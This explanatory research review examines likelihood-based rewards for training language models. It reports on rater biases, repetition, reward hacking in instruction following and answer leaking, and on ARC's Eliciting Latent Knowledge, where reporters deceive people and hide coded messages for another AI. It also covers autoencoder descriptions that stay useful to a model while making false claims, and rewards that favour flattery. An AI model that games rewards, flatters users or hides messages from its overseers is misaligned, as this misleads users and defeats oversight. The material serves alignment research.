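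This argument applies only partly to a reward based on held-out text. A frozen scorer doesn't learn from preference pairs, so it won't develop the bias against synonyms that training caused here. But it can still penalise a correct answer for being worded differently from the stored reply.

### What raters miss

A reward model that predicts people's choices will learn their biases, and it may exaggerate them. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then asked other people to compare the versions. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time. For edits that made the summary longer, both figures were 89%.

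On posts from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, the smaller reward model usually gave the reference summary a higher score when someone added "What should I do?" to it, even though the posters weren't asking for advice. Many other Reddit posts do ask for advice, so the model had probably learned to associate the question with a good summary.

Raters may also reward agreement. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* reports that if you tell its bot you have a dog, it tends to reply that it has one too and loves walking it. The paper notes that such replies can be engaging and that its evaluation was unlikely to penalise them. Flattery presents a similar risk, since raters may enjoy being complimented. Raters who don't know the subject may also be swayed by confidence, because a wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one.

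Other faults are hard to notice in a single conversation. BlenderBot used phrases such as "do you like" and "lot of fun" far more often than people do. Raters saw each short conversation separately, so they had little chance to notice. Further training made the bot repeat itself less, but people found it about as engaging as before, or perhaps slightly less.

Raters can miss even large differences in ability. Askell and colleagues found that crowd workers' ratings rose steadily as models grew from about 200 million to 13 billion parameters, but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. They doubted that the two largest models were equally capable, and attributed the similar ratings to the workers' limited instructions and incentive to finish quickly.

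Comparing answers with expert text could reduce such errors. Suppose one answer to the patient is friendly and detailed but recommends the wrong dose, while another is brief and correct. A rater without medical knowledge might choose the first. Scoring both against a doctor's stored reply should favour the second for its correct dose, but the first could still score higher through gains on the many stylistic tokens.

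The stored text may also be worse than the output. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers rated the first three sentences of a news article above the dataset's reference summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Adjusting for length reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it. To check for labeler mistakes, the researchers examined 20 cases where labelers strongly preferred the opening sentences, and found that 13 of the references left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. A likelihood reward based on these references would also favour predicting their faults.

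The two signals can also work together. Training InstructGPT on preferences made it worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this decline by mixing in predictive-loss updates on pretraining text, and labelers liked the answers just as much.

None of these studies trained two identical models, one on the likelihood of held-out text and the other on human preferences, with the same prompts and amount of training. They are evidence about what each signal measures, but not about how different the resulting assistants would be. This table compares the two signals, assuming the likelihood reward scores a stored reply after the policy's answer.

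| Feature of the answer | Likelihood of a stored reply | Human preference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct but worded differently | May lose reward | Usually makes little difference |
| Better than the stored reply | Earns no extra credit for being better | Earns credit if the rater notices |
| Wrong where the stored reply is right | Tends to lose reward, but style can outweigh the error | Loses only if the rater notices |
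| Right where the stored reply repeats a common mistake | Tends to lose reward | Gains if the rater knows the facts |
| Longer than necessary | No direct effect | Often gains |
| Confident, flattering or agreeable | Gains only if this helps to predict the stored reply | May gain even if the answer is wrong |
| Same phrases in every conversation | No direct penalty | Little penalty if raters see conversations separately |
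| Suited to this user's unstated needs | Counts only if the stored reply reflects them | Counts if the rater is the user or can infer them |

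## What happens when a model is rewarded for the likelihood of its own output?

When the reward is the likelihood of the policy's own response instead of a stored text, the response that earns the most reward is in theory the most probable one. With real language models, the most probable text is often repetitive. After one small model was trained with a bonus of this kind, its responses became much more repetitive and more than three times as long.

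### The most probable text isn't a typical one

Suppose someone asks for a dinner suggestion, and the scorer gives "pasta" a probability of 0.5, "curry" 0.3 and "tacos" 0.2. The log-likelihoods are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. A policy that makes these suggestions in the same proportions earns, on average,

0.5 × (−0.69) + 0.3 × (−1.20) + 0.2 × (−1.61) = −1.03

A policy that always suggests pasta gets a reward of −0.69, and suggesting curry or tacos any of the time lowers the average. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the mode, the most probable output, even though the scorer assigns half the probability to other outputs.

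Pretraining uses the same logarithm without this problem because it adjusts the model's probabilities to fit fixed text. Here, the policy chooses the text, and a scorer whose probabilities don't change evaluates it.

In longer texts, the most probable output can look very odd. If a scorer gives pasta a 50% probability at each of a week's seven dinners, independently of the other nights, and gives every other dish a lower probability, the most probable plan is pasta every night. An average week has pasta only three or four times, and the all-pasta plan has a probability of just 0.8%, but every other plan is less likely.

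Adding the policy's entropy to the reward would solve the problem. The entropy is 0 for a policy that always suggests pasta and 1.03 for one that matches the scorer, so their totals become −0.69 and 0. In general, if π is the policy, q is the scorer and H is the entropy,

E[log q(y)] + H(π) = −KL(π‖q)

The sum of the expected log-likelihood and the policy's entropy is highest when the policy and the scorer are identical. If the entropy is multiplied by a fraction τ, the best policy gives each output y a probability proportional to q(y)^(1/τ), where q(y) is the scorer's probability for that output. This policy would suggest pasta 66% of the time with τ = 0.5 and 99% of the time with τ = 0.1. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues prove an equivalent result in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020).

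A KL penalty also adds some entropy, because it discourages the policy from dropping outputs that have some probability under the reference model. If the reference model is also the scorer, a penalty with coefficient β has the same effect as τ = β / (1 + β). A coefficient of 1 still makes pasta too common, at 66%, and a coefficient of 0.001 makes the policy choose the most likely output almost every time.

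### Loops, empty replies and the likelihood trap

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. When GPT-2 always chose the most probable next token, its text had a perplexity of 1.50, compared with 12.38 for human text. But 73.66% of these continuations ended in a repeating loop, compared with 0.28% of the human ones.

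Loops are probable because each repetition of a phrase makes the next repetition more likely. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) attribute this partly to the training objective. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, they found that the objective gives repeats and common words more probability than they have in human writing. Holtzman and colleagues doubt that larger models alone would fix this. They conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so human text rarely stays highly predictable for long.

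Whether the reward adds or averages log-probabilities determines which kind of bad text scores best. With a sum, every extra token lowers the score, so the best response may be almost empty. When Holtzman and colleagues searched more widely for probable continuations, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately. With an average, repetition raises the score. Suppose the first 10 tokens of a response have an average log-probability of −2, and repeating them gives −0.05 per token. Repeating them nine times raises the average from −2 to about −0.25.

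Zhang and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 100 continuations, each 30 tokens long, written by GPT-2. Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58, or −1.9 per token, and then fell, a pattern the researchers call the likelihood trap. In one example about a football team, a reasonable continuation had a log-likelihood of −74, while one that mostly repeated the prompt had a log-likelihood of −14.

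Fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's ordinary samples were beyond the turning point, so someone checking the reward on ordinary samples would find likelihood a fairly good guide to quality. But training on that reward would push the policy past the turning point, where likelihood is no longer a good guide.

Zhang and colleagues tried favouring likely text while discarding anything beyond the turning point, but this did worse than every other sampling method they tested. One reason was that they used the same cutoff for every prompt, which removed almost nothing for some prompts and nearly half the samples for others. Quality also varied among texts with equal likelihoods. When the researchers paired such texts, people preferred those sampled with a moderate bias towards probable tokens over those sampled without it.

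### A bonus for likely responses

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* tests the reward directly in training. Its prompts combine a request with constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Rewarding the constraints alone teaches the policy to neglect the request. When asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, one trained model satisfied the constraint by replying only "config".

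The paper uses Bayes' rule to identify what this reward leaves out. For a request x, constraints c and response y,

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | x, y) × p(y | x)

The program's check stands in for the first factor, but nothing represents the second, which is the likelihood of the response given the request alone. The natural repair is to add it. In this experiment, a frozen copy of the starting model computed the average log-likelihood per token, and any response that satisfied at least one constraint received a bonus of

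0.1 × exp(average log-likelihood)

The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, rated each response from 1 to 10 on how well it answered the request. The last three rows show results for CALIF, the paper's alternative method.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
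| None | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Constraints and likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

The bonus made responses far more likely, but their quality was less than half that of the starting model's responses. Only 17.7% of their two-token sequences were unique, down from 71.3%. The average length suggests that many responses repeated themselves until they reached the 2,048-token limit.

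Most of the fall in quality came from rewarding the constraints, which had already lowered it to 2.16. The bonus did not restore the quality, and it replaced responses that were too short with ones that were too long.

The bonus had this much influence even though it can't exceed 0.1, while satisfying every constraint earns 1. When all eight of the policy's responses to a prompt satisfy the same constraints, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and GRPO's rescaling makes that small difference matter as much as a large one.

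### Keeping likelihood within a range

CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following) stops rewarding likelihood once it reaches a normal level. Before training, the starting model writes one response to each full prompt and another to the request without its constraints. The average log-likelihoods of these responses, both computed from the request alone, set the lower and upper bounds.

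Suppose the bounds for a prompt are −1.6 and −1.1, and a response satisfies all the constraints. It then receives:

- 1 if its log-likelihood is below −1.6, since it may not answer the request
- 1.1 if it is between −1.6 and −1.1
- 0 if it is above −1.1, since it may be repetitive

The policy gets no extra reward for becoming more predictable within the range, and it loses the whole reward if it becomes so predictable that it leaves the range. Each prompt has its own range, which avoids the problem with a single cutoff. The table shows that both bounds matter. Without the lower bound, the policy wrote very short responses again, and without the upper bound, responses became longer and worse.

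Across five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, CALIF slightly raised average quality, from 4.51 to 4.59, while training on constraints alone lowered it to 2.96. CALIF improved constraint satisfaction by 7.7 points, compared with 18.0 for training on constraints alone, although some of that larger improvement came from responses that barely answered the request.

A stronger KL penalty was not a good substitute. Without a likelihood bonus, a KL coefficient of 0.05 kept the small Qwen model's quality at 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose by less than one point. The paper doesn't report whether a stronger penalty would have prevented repetition with the direct bonus.

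CALIF assumes that the starting model already answers requests well. A normal likelihood doesn't guarantee a good answer. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) includes a method designed to write low-quality text with the same perplexity as human text. The policies in these experiments don't seem to have learned to produce such text, but they might with longer training.

### Scoring with a different model

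In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) report gains from a reward that closely resembles the failed bonus. They also reward likely responses, but a separate, frozen model, usually from a different family, scores the likelihood. They trained small policies, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts without reference answers or preference labels. Two language models then compared the trained models' responses with those of the starting models. The trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win.

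The paper also says that the method matches DPO, a standard way of training on preference pairs. This slightly overstates the result, since the DPO model won 56% of direct comparisons between the two.

To see what the second model contributes, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with several scorers. This table compares the results with the starting model and with Qwen's own instruction-tuned version:

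| Scorer | Wins against starting model (%) | Wins against instruction-tuned version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.0 |
| Model with random weights | 55.8 | 22.8 |
| The same Qwen model | 63.0 | 25.2 |
| Larger Gemma model | 70.0 | 34.0 |

The Gemma scorer helped most, probably because its likelihoods contain information about good answers that the policy lacks. Training a small model to write text to which a better model assigns high likelihood is close to distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one. A separate scorer is also less likely to reward the policy's own mistakes.

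A second model doesn't remove the pull towards the mode, however. The reward still has no entropy term, as the paper's own formula makes clear:

E[log q(y)] = −H(π) − KL(π‖q)

The policy can raise the reward by moving closer to the scorer or by making its outputs less varied. Gorbett and Shirazi say that a KL penalty towards the starting model limits this drift. Such a penalty would favour responses that are likely under both models, but the paper's training details list its coefficient as zero, so the penalty can't explain the results.

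A more likely reason the policies didn't collapse is that training was short, a single pass over the prompts. The reward also applied to each token separately, so a token that started a loop received no credit for making later tokens easier to predict. This may have made loops slower to develop. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that longer training might cause collapse.

Some of the trained models' answers were also fluent but wrong. When asked for the capital of Australia, a starting model answered only that it was Canberra. The trained version falsely added that Canberra is the country's largest city and lies on the northern coast.

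Language models may also favor likely text when they judge responses. In *Perplexity-Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote documents with varying amounts of randomness while keeping their meaning nearly the same. Search models generally gave higher relevance scores to the more predictable versions. The paper also cites evidence of a similar bias in language models used as judges, which could have inflated the win rates. But GPT-5.6 Sol gave very low ratings to the repetitive responses in the instruction-following experiment, so this bias has limits.

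### Perplexity as a judge of finished text

Perplexity can also misjudge text that nobody has optimised for it. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 to score passages from carefully selected Wikipedia articles, then made simple changes to them:

- **Repetition.** Repeating the last ten tokens twelve times lowered the average perplexity from 412 to 4.8. The original average is inflated by a few extreme passages, but perplexity fell in every case.
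- **Length.** Short passages usually had higher perplexity. Two sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6 when joined, because the model could use the first sentence to predict the second.
- **Punctuation.** Removing only the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280.

A policy rewarded for low perplexity could use the first two effects without improving its answer, as the small Qwen model seems to have done.

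Unpredictable text can also be good. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, measured the perplexity of scientific abstracts with models trained before the papers appeared. Among 8,005 conference papers, those with higher perplexity received slightly better average reviewer ratings, and award-winning papers also had higher perplexity. But in the humanities, the least surprising work was the most cited and celebrated.

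The correlation with ratings was as low as 0.03 for some models, which would explain only about 0.1% of the variation. That is too weak to be a reason to recommend surprising prose, but it also doesn't support the idea that more predictable papers are better.

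## Can text improve a prediction without helping a human reader?

Text can improve a prediction without helping the person who reads it. It can reveal an answer without explaining it, or carry information that only another model can use. Even a false statement can improve a person's predictions. Alignment researchers analyzed these possibilities in 2021 and 2022, before most of the training methods described here existed, and experiments from 2026 support part of their concern.

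### Stating the answer instead of explaining it

Suppose a student asks for help with an equation whose solution is 7. One tutor replies that the answer is 7, while another shows how to isolate the unknown and get 7. After reading either reply, a model would predict the stored answer with near certainty, so both replies earn about the same likelihood reward, but only the worked solution helps the student with the next equation.

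Hiding the stored answer from the policy doesn't prevent this, because a capable policy can work the answer out or guess it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a similar problem with rewards for a correct final answer. A model that guesses an answer and then verifies it gets the same reward as one that derives it, and more than one that gives up. The paper conjectures that this is why models take such shortcuts, but leaves a training experiment to future work.

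Some methods deliberately show the policy the answer. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) trains a teacher model that sees both a problem and its solution and writes an explanation connecting them. A frozen student model then reads the problem and the explanation, and the teacher's reward rises with the probability the student assigns to the solution. The teacher could earn this reward most easily by repeating the solution in its explanation.

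To discourage that, the reward subtracts a KL divergence computed over the explanation. At each token, it compares the predictions of the teacher, which has the solution, with those of the student, which has only the problem and the explanation so far. Suppose the explanation opens with "The answer is" and the teacher gives "7" a probability of 0.95, while the student gives it 0.02. If we treat every other token as a single alternative, the divergence at that point is 3.5 nats. After a full derivation, the student would also expect "7", so stating it would add almost nothing to the penalty. The term therefore penalises steps that the teacher expects but the student does not, and these can include brilliant and necessary ones.

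Cetin and colleagues then fine-tuned new students on the explanations and tested them on problems. Students with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.5% across three mathematics and science tests, compared with 46.6% for students trained on cleaned-up reasoning from far larger models. These scores are better evidence of useful teaching than a higher likelihood would be, because the students had no explanation to read during the test. But the students were language models, and a step that a language model predicts easily may still confuse a person.

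*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), which trains tutors by reinforcement learning, checks for leaks by having a judge read the conversation. The judge is instructed to assess whether the teacher guided the student or gave away the answer or the key steps too early. The judge can be wrong, but it at least considers how the student reached the answer.

### A penalty for sudden drops in perplexity

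*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents ReQueR, a method that trains one model, the refiner, to rewrite questions so that other models, the solvers, can answer them more easily. For example, the refiner might replace a story about weights with a pair of equations. The refiner gets a reward of 1 if the solver's answer is correct, but it can also earn this reward by solving the problem itself and leaking the answer in the rewritten question. ReQueR looks for such leaks using only perplexity.

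A separate model therefore measures the perplexity of the correct answer y after the original question x and after the rewritten question x′. The refiner loses 1 point if

PPL(y | x) / PPL(y | x′) > 5

This is equivalent to a log-likelihood gain of more than ln 5, or 1.61 nats per token. Other methods reward such a gain, but here it is a sign of cheating.

The penalty seems to help modestly. Without it, accuracy on validation questions rose quickly but declined late in training, and final scores were 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points lower across three solvers and two mathematics tests. The refiner trained without the penalty still did much better than it had before reinforcement learning.

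To choose the threshold, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues inserted leaks into some rewritten questions and tried to detect them. With a threshold of 4, the check caught 87.3% of the leaks, and 96.7% of the questions it flagged contained one. With a threshold of 10, it caught only about half. The test did not include leaks that a policy had learned to hide, and training against the penalty could favour hints that stay just below the threshold. For example, a hint that narrows 40 equally likely answers to 10 lowers the perplexity by a factor of 4 and is not penalised.

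The check also can't detect any leak when the answer is easy to guess. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so the ratio can't exceed the answer's original perplexity. If a question has four equally likely options, the ratio is at most 4, which is too low to trigger the penalty even if the refiner names the correct option. This probably mattered little for ReQueR, which trained on mathematics problems whose answers were mostly open-ended, but it would matter for a patient's yes-or-no question.

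A more basic problem is that a good explanation also makes the answer more predictable. The paper gives three examples of leaks for a question about how many real solutions an equation has, where the answer is 7:

| Text in the rewritten question | Perplexity of the answer | Ratio to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original question only | 35.81 | – |
| The answer equals 2³ − 1 | 2.05 | 17.5 |
| The answer is seven | 1.10 | 32.6 |
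| A count of the roots, ending in 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 | 1.83 | 19.6 |

The penalty flags all three, but the last one explains why there are seven solutions. Flagging it makes sense in ReQueR, where the refiner is supposed to clarify the question and leave the solving to another model. Applied to a tutor, the same penalty would discourage teaching. It would even penalize the count of the roots more heavily than the disguised answer 2³ − 1.

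Subtracting the gain on an unrelated text corrects for vague story plans, but it wouldn't catch a leaked answer either, because a leaked answer is completely specific to its problem. A better test would be whether the text also helps a student solve a similar problem with a different answer. Text that shows how the roots were counted might help the student do that, while text that only states the answer, "seven", wouldn't.

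### The diamond in the vault

With a mathematics problem, a reader can check whether the text explains the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, has studied the harder case in which nobody can check the text's claims. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this case with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault.

The system includes a predictor, which uses the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But a video can look good because someone has tampered with the camera or replaced the diamond with a fake. To predict such a video correctly, the predictor would presumably have to represent the tampering internally, even though a person watching the video couldn't see it.

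The researchers want to add a reporter, a model that reads those internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where people know the right answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on those cases:

- **The direct translator** converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the diamond is gone, it says so.
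- **The human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video. If the theft is invisible, it says that the diamond is safe.

If people sometimes label the training cases wrongly, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues analyse training methods as a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker describes a possible situation where it would produce a dishonest reporter. One consistent counterexample defeats the proposal, even if the situation is unlikely. The arguments that follow are therefore about what a reward could favour in the worst case, not what training usually produces.

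### Rewarding answers that help another AI

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, at least half of the winning entries proposed giving the reporter's answers to a second AI and rewarding the reporter if they helped that AI with some task. Most often, the task was to guess the predictor's internal state, but in some versions it was to predict future observations. This is close to a likelihood reward, with the reporter as the policy and the second AI as the scorer.

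Rewarding useful answers is appealing because a human simulator's answers contain little that isn't already in the video. Suppose the diamond is missing in 10% of the cases where the video shows it safely in place. A human simulator says "yes" every time, so a second AI that has seen the video learns nothing. The direct translator says "no" whenever the diamond is missing, which gives the second AI 0.33 nats of information on average. Rewarding varied answers wouldn't work, because a reporter could vary them at random, but rewarding useful ones seems to prevent this.

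In the Alignment Research Center's first counterexample, a reporter can hide information in its choice of words. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "The diamond is still sitting on its pedestal" mean the same to a person, but the second AI could learn to treat them as different signals. A free choice among 16 wordings can carry ln 16 = 2.77 nats, over eight times as much as the honest answers carried and equal to the reward for the corrected drug dose in the earlier example. A dishonest reporter could therefore tell people that the diamond is safe and still be very useful to the second AI.

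The reporter could also encode information in its answers to questions that people can't answer. For example, if nobody knows whether a guard outside the building is left-handed, the reporter can say "yes" or "no" according to a code. Such answers can carry more information than true ones, unless the true answers are already as unpredictable as possible.

This argument assumes that the second AI can learn the code, as it could if it trained alongside the reporter. A frozen scorer, such as the one that scored plans for the next chapter of a novel, can't learn a new code. The policy would have to discover wordings that the scorer already responds to, which limits coded communication but doesn't prevent it.

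### Restricting the answers, and the harder counterexample

Many entrants anticipated these codes and proposed two kinds of fix. One removes freedom in the wording, either by stripping out everything except the meaning or by allowing only a few answers, such as "yes" and "no". The other requires the answers to be consistent with each other, so that the reporter can't invent each one separately. For example, if one answer is that a thief entered through the roof, another can't be that the roof has no opening.

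In the harder counterexample, the reporter invents a complete and consistent story about what is happening in the vault. Many such stories fit everything people can observe, and the reporter sends a message by choosing among them. Suppose four yes-or-no details are independent and invisible to the camera. They allow 16 consistent stories, so the reporter can again send 2.77 nats, even though every answer is a single word.

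ARC gives the dark side of the moon as an extreme example of something that no other answer constrains. Leaving out irrelevant questions would fix that, but not cases where tampering is possible. If a camera might be showing false images, its footage can't establish what is in the room, who has been there, how they got in, or whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The last question is the most important, and the reporter may base its answer on the message it sends, whether or not the answer is true.

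ARC concedes that finding such stories might take too much computation. The reporter must keep hundreds of answers consistent and the second AI must decode them, which could be harder than translating honestly. ARC treats the counterexample as an additional pessimistic assumption about the world, so it awarded prizes to proposals that only this counterexample could defeat.

### Routing understanding through human concepts

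Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won a prize for a stricter version of the idea. In their design, one part of the system studies the observations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Another part must predict the rest of the video and can learn about the situation only by asking those questions. All the system's understanding therefore has to be expressed in concepts that people use.

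If the answering part only says what a person would believe, its answers leave out any further information the system has, and the predictions get worse. Honest answers would preserve more of that information. This creates an incentive for honesty only if the training data includes situations where good predictions require more than human understanding.

The two parts could still get around the restriction if the predicting part asked for a description of the raw input and worked everything out itself, or if the answers contained a code. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar suggest penalising long or highly variable answers, as well as questions and answers that don't resemble human ones. They accept that these penalties wouldn't stop every code. Requiring short, human-like answers might also make the system worse at prediction, which would give developers a reason to build one without the restriction.

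ARC discusses a similar proposal in which the predictor hands part of its work to a model that reasons like a person. In ARC's counterexample, a reporter describes an imaginary computer in the corner of the room whose output supposedly determines what happens next. The human-like model then works out what the computer would produce, which is a calculation the predictor needs. The description is useful for prediction even though it has almost nothing to do with the room.

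### Does a human scorer close the gap?

One response is to reward text that helps a person predict the video. People are unlikely to pick up a code that depends on which of 16 equivalent phrasings is used, so this would make hidden messages much harder to send. However, it would also reward false statements that fit what the person will see.

Suppose a thief has swapped the diamond for a convincing fake, so the camera will still show a diamond. If the reporter's text states only that the diamond is gone, a person reading it might give the actual video a probability of 5%, for a loss of 3.0 nats. If the text falsely states that the diamond is safe, the person might give the video 99%, for a loss of 0.01 nats. A truthful text that mentions the fake could do about as well, but it would have to be longer than the false one.

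ARC argues that false answers can even improve prediction more than true ones. A human simulator can look at the entire predicted video and then give the answers a person would give after watching it. Those answers describe a world that works as the person expects, so they are easy to use for prediction. Simulating a person this thoroughly takes more computation, which might favour honesty. But ARC thinks the predictor could sometimes recognise that tampering will succeed before it knows what really happened.

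A human scorer also wouldn't help in the earlier case, where doctors write an outdated dose out of habit, because the text to be predicted stays the same.

### Learning the prior

Christiano's idea of "learning the prior" also uses human predictions, but with a check on the text itself. Christiano and colleagues discuss it under the name imitative generalization. Suppose people need to forecast future events and have more historical data than anyone could read. The method searches for a text Z, perhaps a few pages of assumptions and background facts, that makes the historical outcomes easy for people to predict. It chooses the text that maximises

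log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

Here x is a past question, y is what happened, and f is a model trained to imitate the forecasts people make after reading the text Z. The sum is a likelihood reward over the whole dataset. The first term is how plausible people judge Z to be before they see how well it predicts.

The model f is trained to imitate people and not on the outcomes themselves, so its training doesn't reward learning a private code. A single short text is also used for thousands of questions, so it has little room to leak individual answers. Both are advantages over rewarding a separate note on each question.

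But the plausibility term counts only once, while the prediction term grows with the data. Suppose people give an ordinary theory a probability of 10% and a strange one a probability of 1 in 100,000. The ordinary theory has an average loss of 0.60 nats per outcome, and the strange one has 0.55. After 100 outcomes, the ordinary theory has the higher total, −62.3 against −66.5. After 1,000, the strange theory has the higher total, −561.5 against −602.3. If the strange theory is true, evidence should outweigh the prior belief in this way, but the same effect means that a modest preference for plausible text won't reliably block a false theory that predicts well.

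The method takes a lot of human work, because people have to make enough forecasts to train f and judge the plausibility of many candidate texts. If f imitates them badly on unusual texts, the search may find texts that score well because of its errors. The method also can't easily exceed what people can do after reading a few pages. Christiano suggests letting Z grow into a library, with AI systems helping people to use it or debating what it implies, but those systems would have to be trustworthy too.

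Even if all this worked, the best text for prediction might not mention the things people care about. It could describe the vault using unfamiliar physics with no concept of a diamond or a robber. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. People could use the text to predict the video accurately and still not know whether the diamond was there.

### What happened when researchers tried it

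Anthropic has since built something very close to ARC's most common prize-winning proposal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to describe in words another model's activation, a long list of numbers that represents its internal state. A separate model reads only that description and tries to reconstruct the activation. The first model gets more reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. Anthropic's introduction to the work, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that descriptions are tested by reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation means, so nobody can check a description directly.

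The researchers point out that nothing in this objective requires the descriptions to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They kept the text readable by first training both models on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and adding a KL penalty. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, up from 30% to 40% after the initial training on summaries.

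The descriptions also helped people. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In another test, a description indicated that the model planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to say "mouse", converted the change back into numbers and added it to the model's activation. The rhyme changed about half the time, so at least some of the information was in the plain meaning of the words.

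But many specific claims in the descriptions were false. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king who isn't mentioned in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and trust a claim more if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens.

A follow-up, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested whether accurate reconstruction requires true statements. The experimenters trained one version of the system on normal summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each claim fitted the original text. Both versions then received the same reinforcement learning:

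| Initial summaries | Variation captured, before → after | Plausible claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 61% → 70% | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 33% → 68% | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The version that started with falsehoods ended up almost as useful to the second model as the normal version, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. In the normal version, the descriptions became more useful to the second model but less accurate for a human reader. Training did remove useless text. When a system started with summaries that all ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps.

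These experiments used one small model and relatively little data. Anthropic's system for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate: 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were judged plausible. But it captured only 61% of the variation, less than the small system trained on falsehoods, so reconstruction is a poor guide to which system makes more accurate claims.

The false claims may contain patterns that the second model learned to use, but the result doesn't prove that the models invented a secret code. A simpler explanation is that a few correct words may account for most of the reward, so training does little to correct everything else. Even the deliberately false summaries almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and a system trained only on the paragraph about those words still captured 67% of the variation.

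## What changes when the scored text is the user's reply?

A stored document can't show whether an answer helped the user, but the user's next message sometimes can. If a patient writes "that isn't what I asked", the answer probably failed in some way, even if it closely resembled a doctor's stored reply. But the answer also affects what the patient writes next, so a policy can now raise its reward by changing the scored text.

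Rewarding a response for increasing the probability of an approving reply encourages flattery. If the reward instead depends on how easy the user's actual reply is to predict, it encourages the policy to steer users towards predictable replies, whether or not they are satisfied.

### Follow-up Likelihood as Reward

Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, test a reward for making approval likely, called Follow-up Likelihood as Reward (FLR). They wrote 60 short replies that a user might send after reading a response. The replies cover three aspects of helpfulness, with ten approving and ten disapproving replies for each:

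| Category | Approving example | Disapproving example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "That makes perfect sense!" | "What are you trying to say?" |
| Engagingness | "This is very interesting." | "You're really boring." |
| Instruction-following | "That's exactly what I asked for." | "You didn't follow my instructions." |

To score a response y to a request x, a language model computes the log-likelihood of each of the 60 replies as the user's next message. The score for each category is

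mean log q(approving reply | x, y) − mean log q(disapproving reply | x, y)

and the reward is the average over the three categories. Suppose that after a clear answer, the approving replies in one category average −9 nats and the disapproving ones −14, for a score of 5. If a muddled answer changes the averages to −11 and −12, its score is 1.

The score picked the better of two responses 54.7% of the time using only the approving replies, and 57.5% using only the disapproving ones. Using the difference between the two scores raised accuracy to 66.4%, likely because some responses make every kind of chatty reply more probable, and subtracting removes this effect.

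The researchers, not real users, wrote the replies, and a language model estimates how likely a person would be to say each one. The researchers argue that a model fine-tuned on conversations has learned that complaints tend to follow bad answers.

The table compares FLR with reward models trained on preference data. It shows average accuracy on eight sets of preference pairs and average correlation with the ratings in four other datasets. The FLR scorer is Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

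| Scoring method | Accuracy on pairs (%) | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the response itself | 56.3 | 0.106 |
| PairRM | 65.5 | – |
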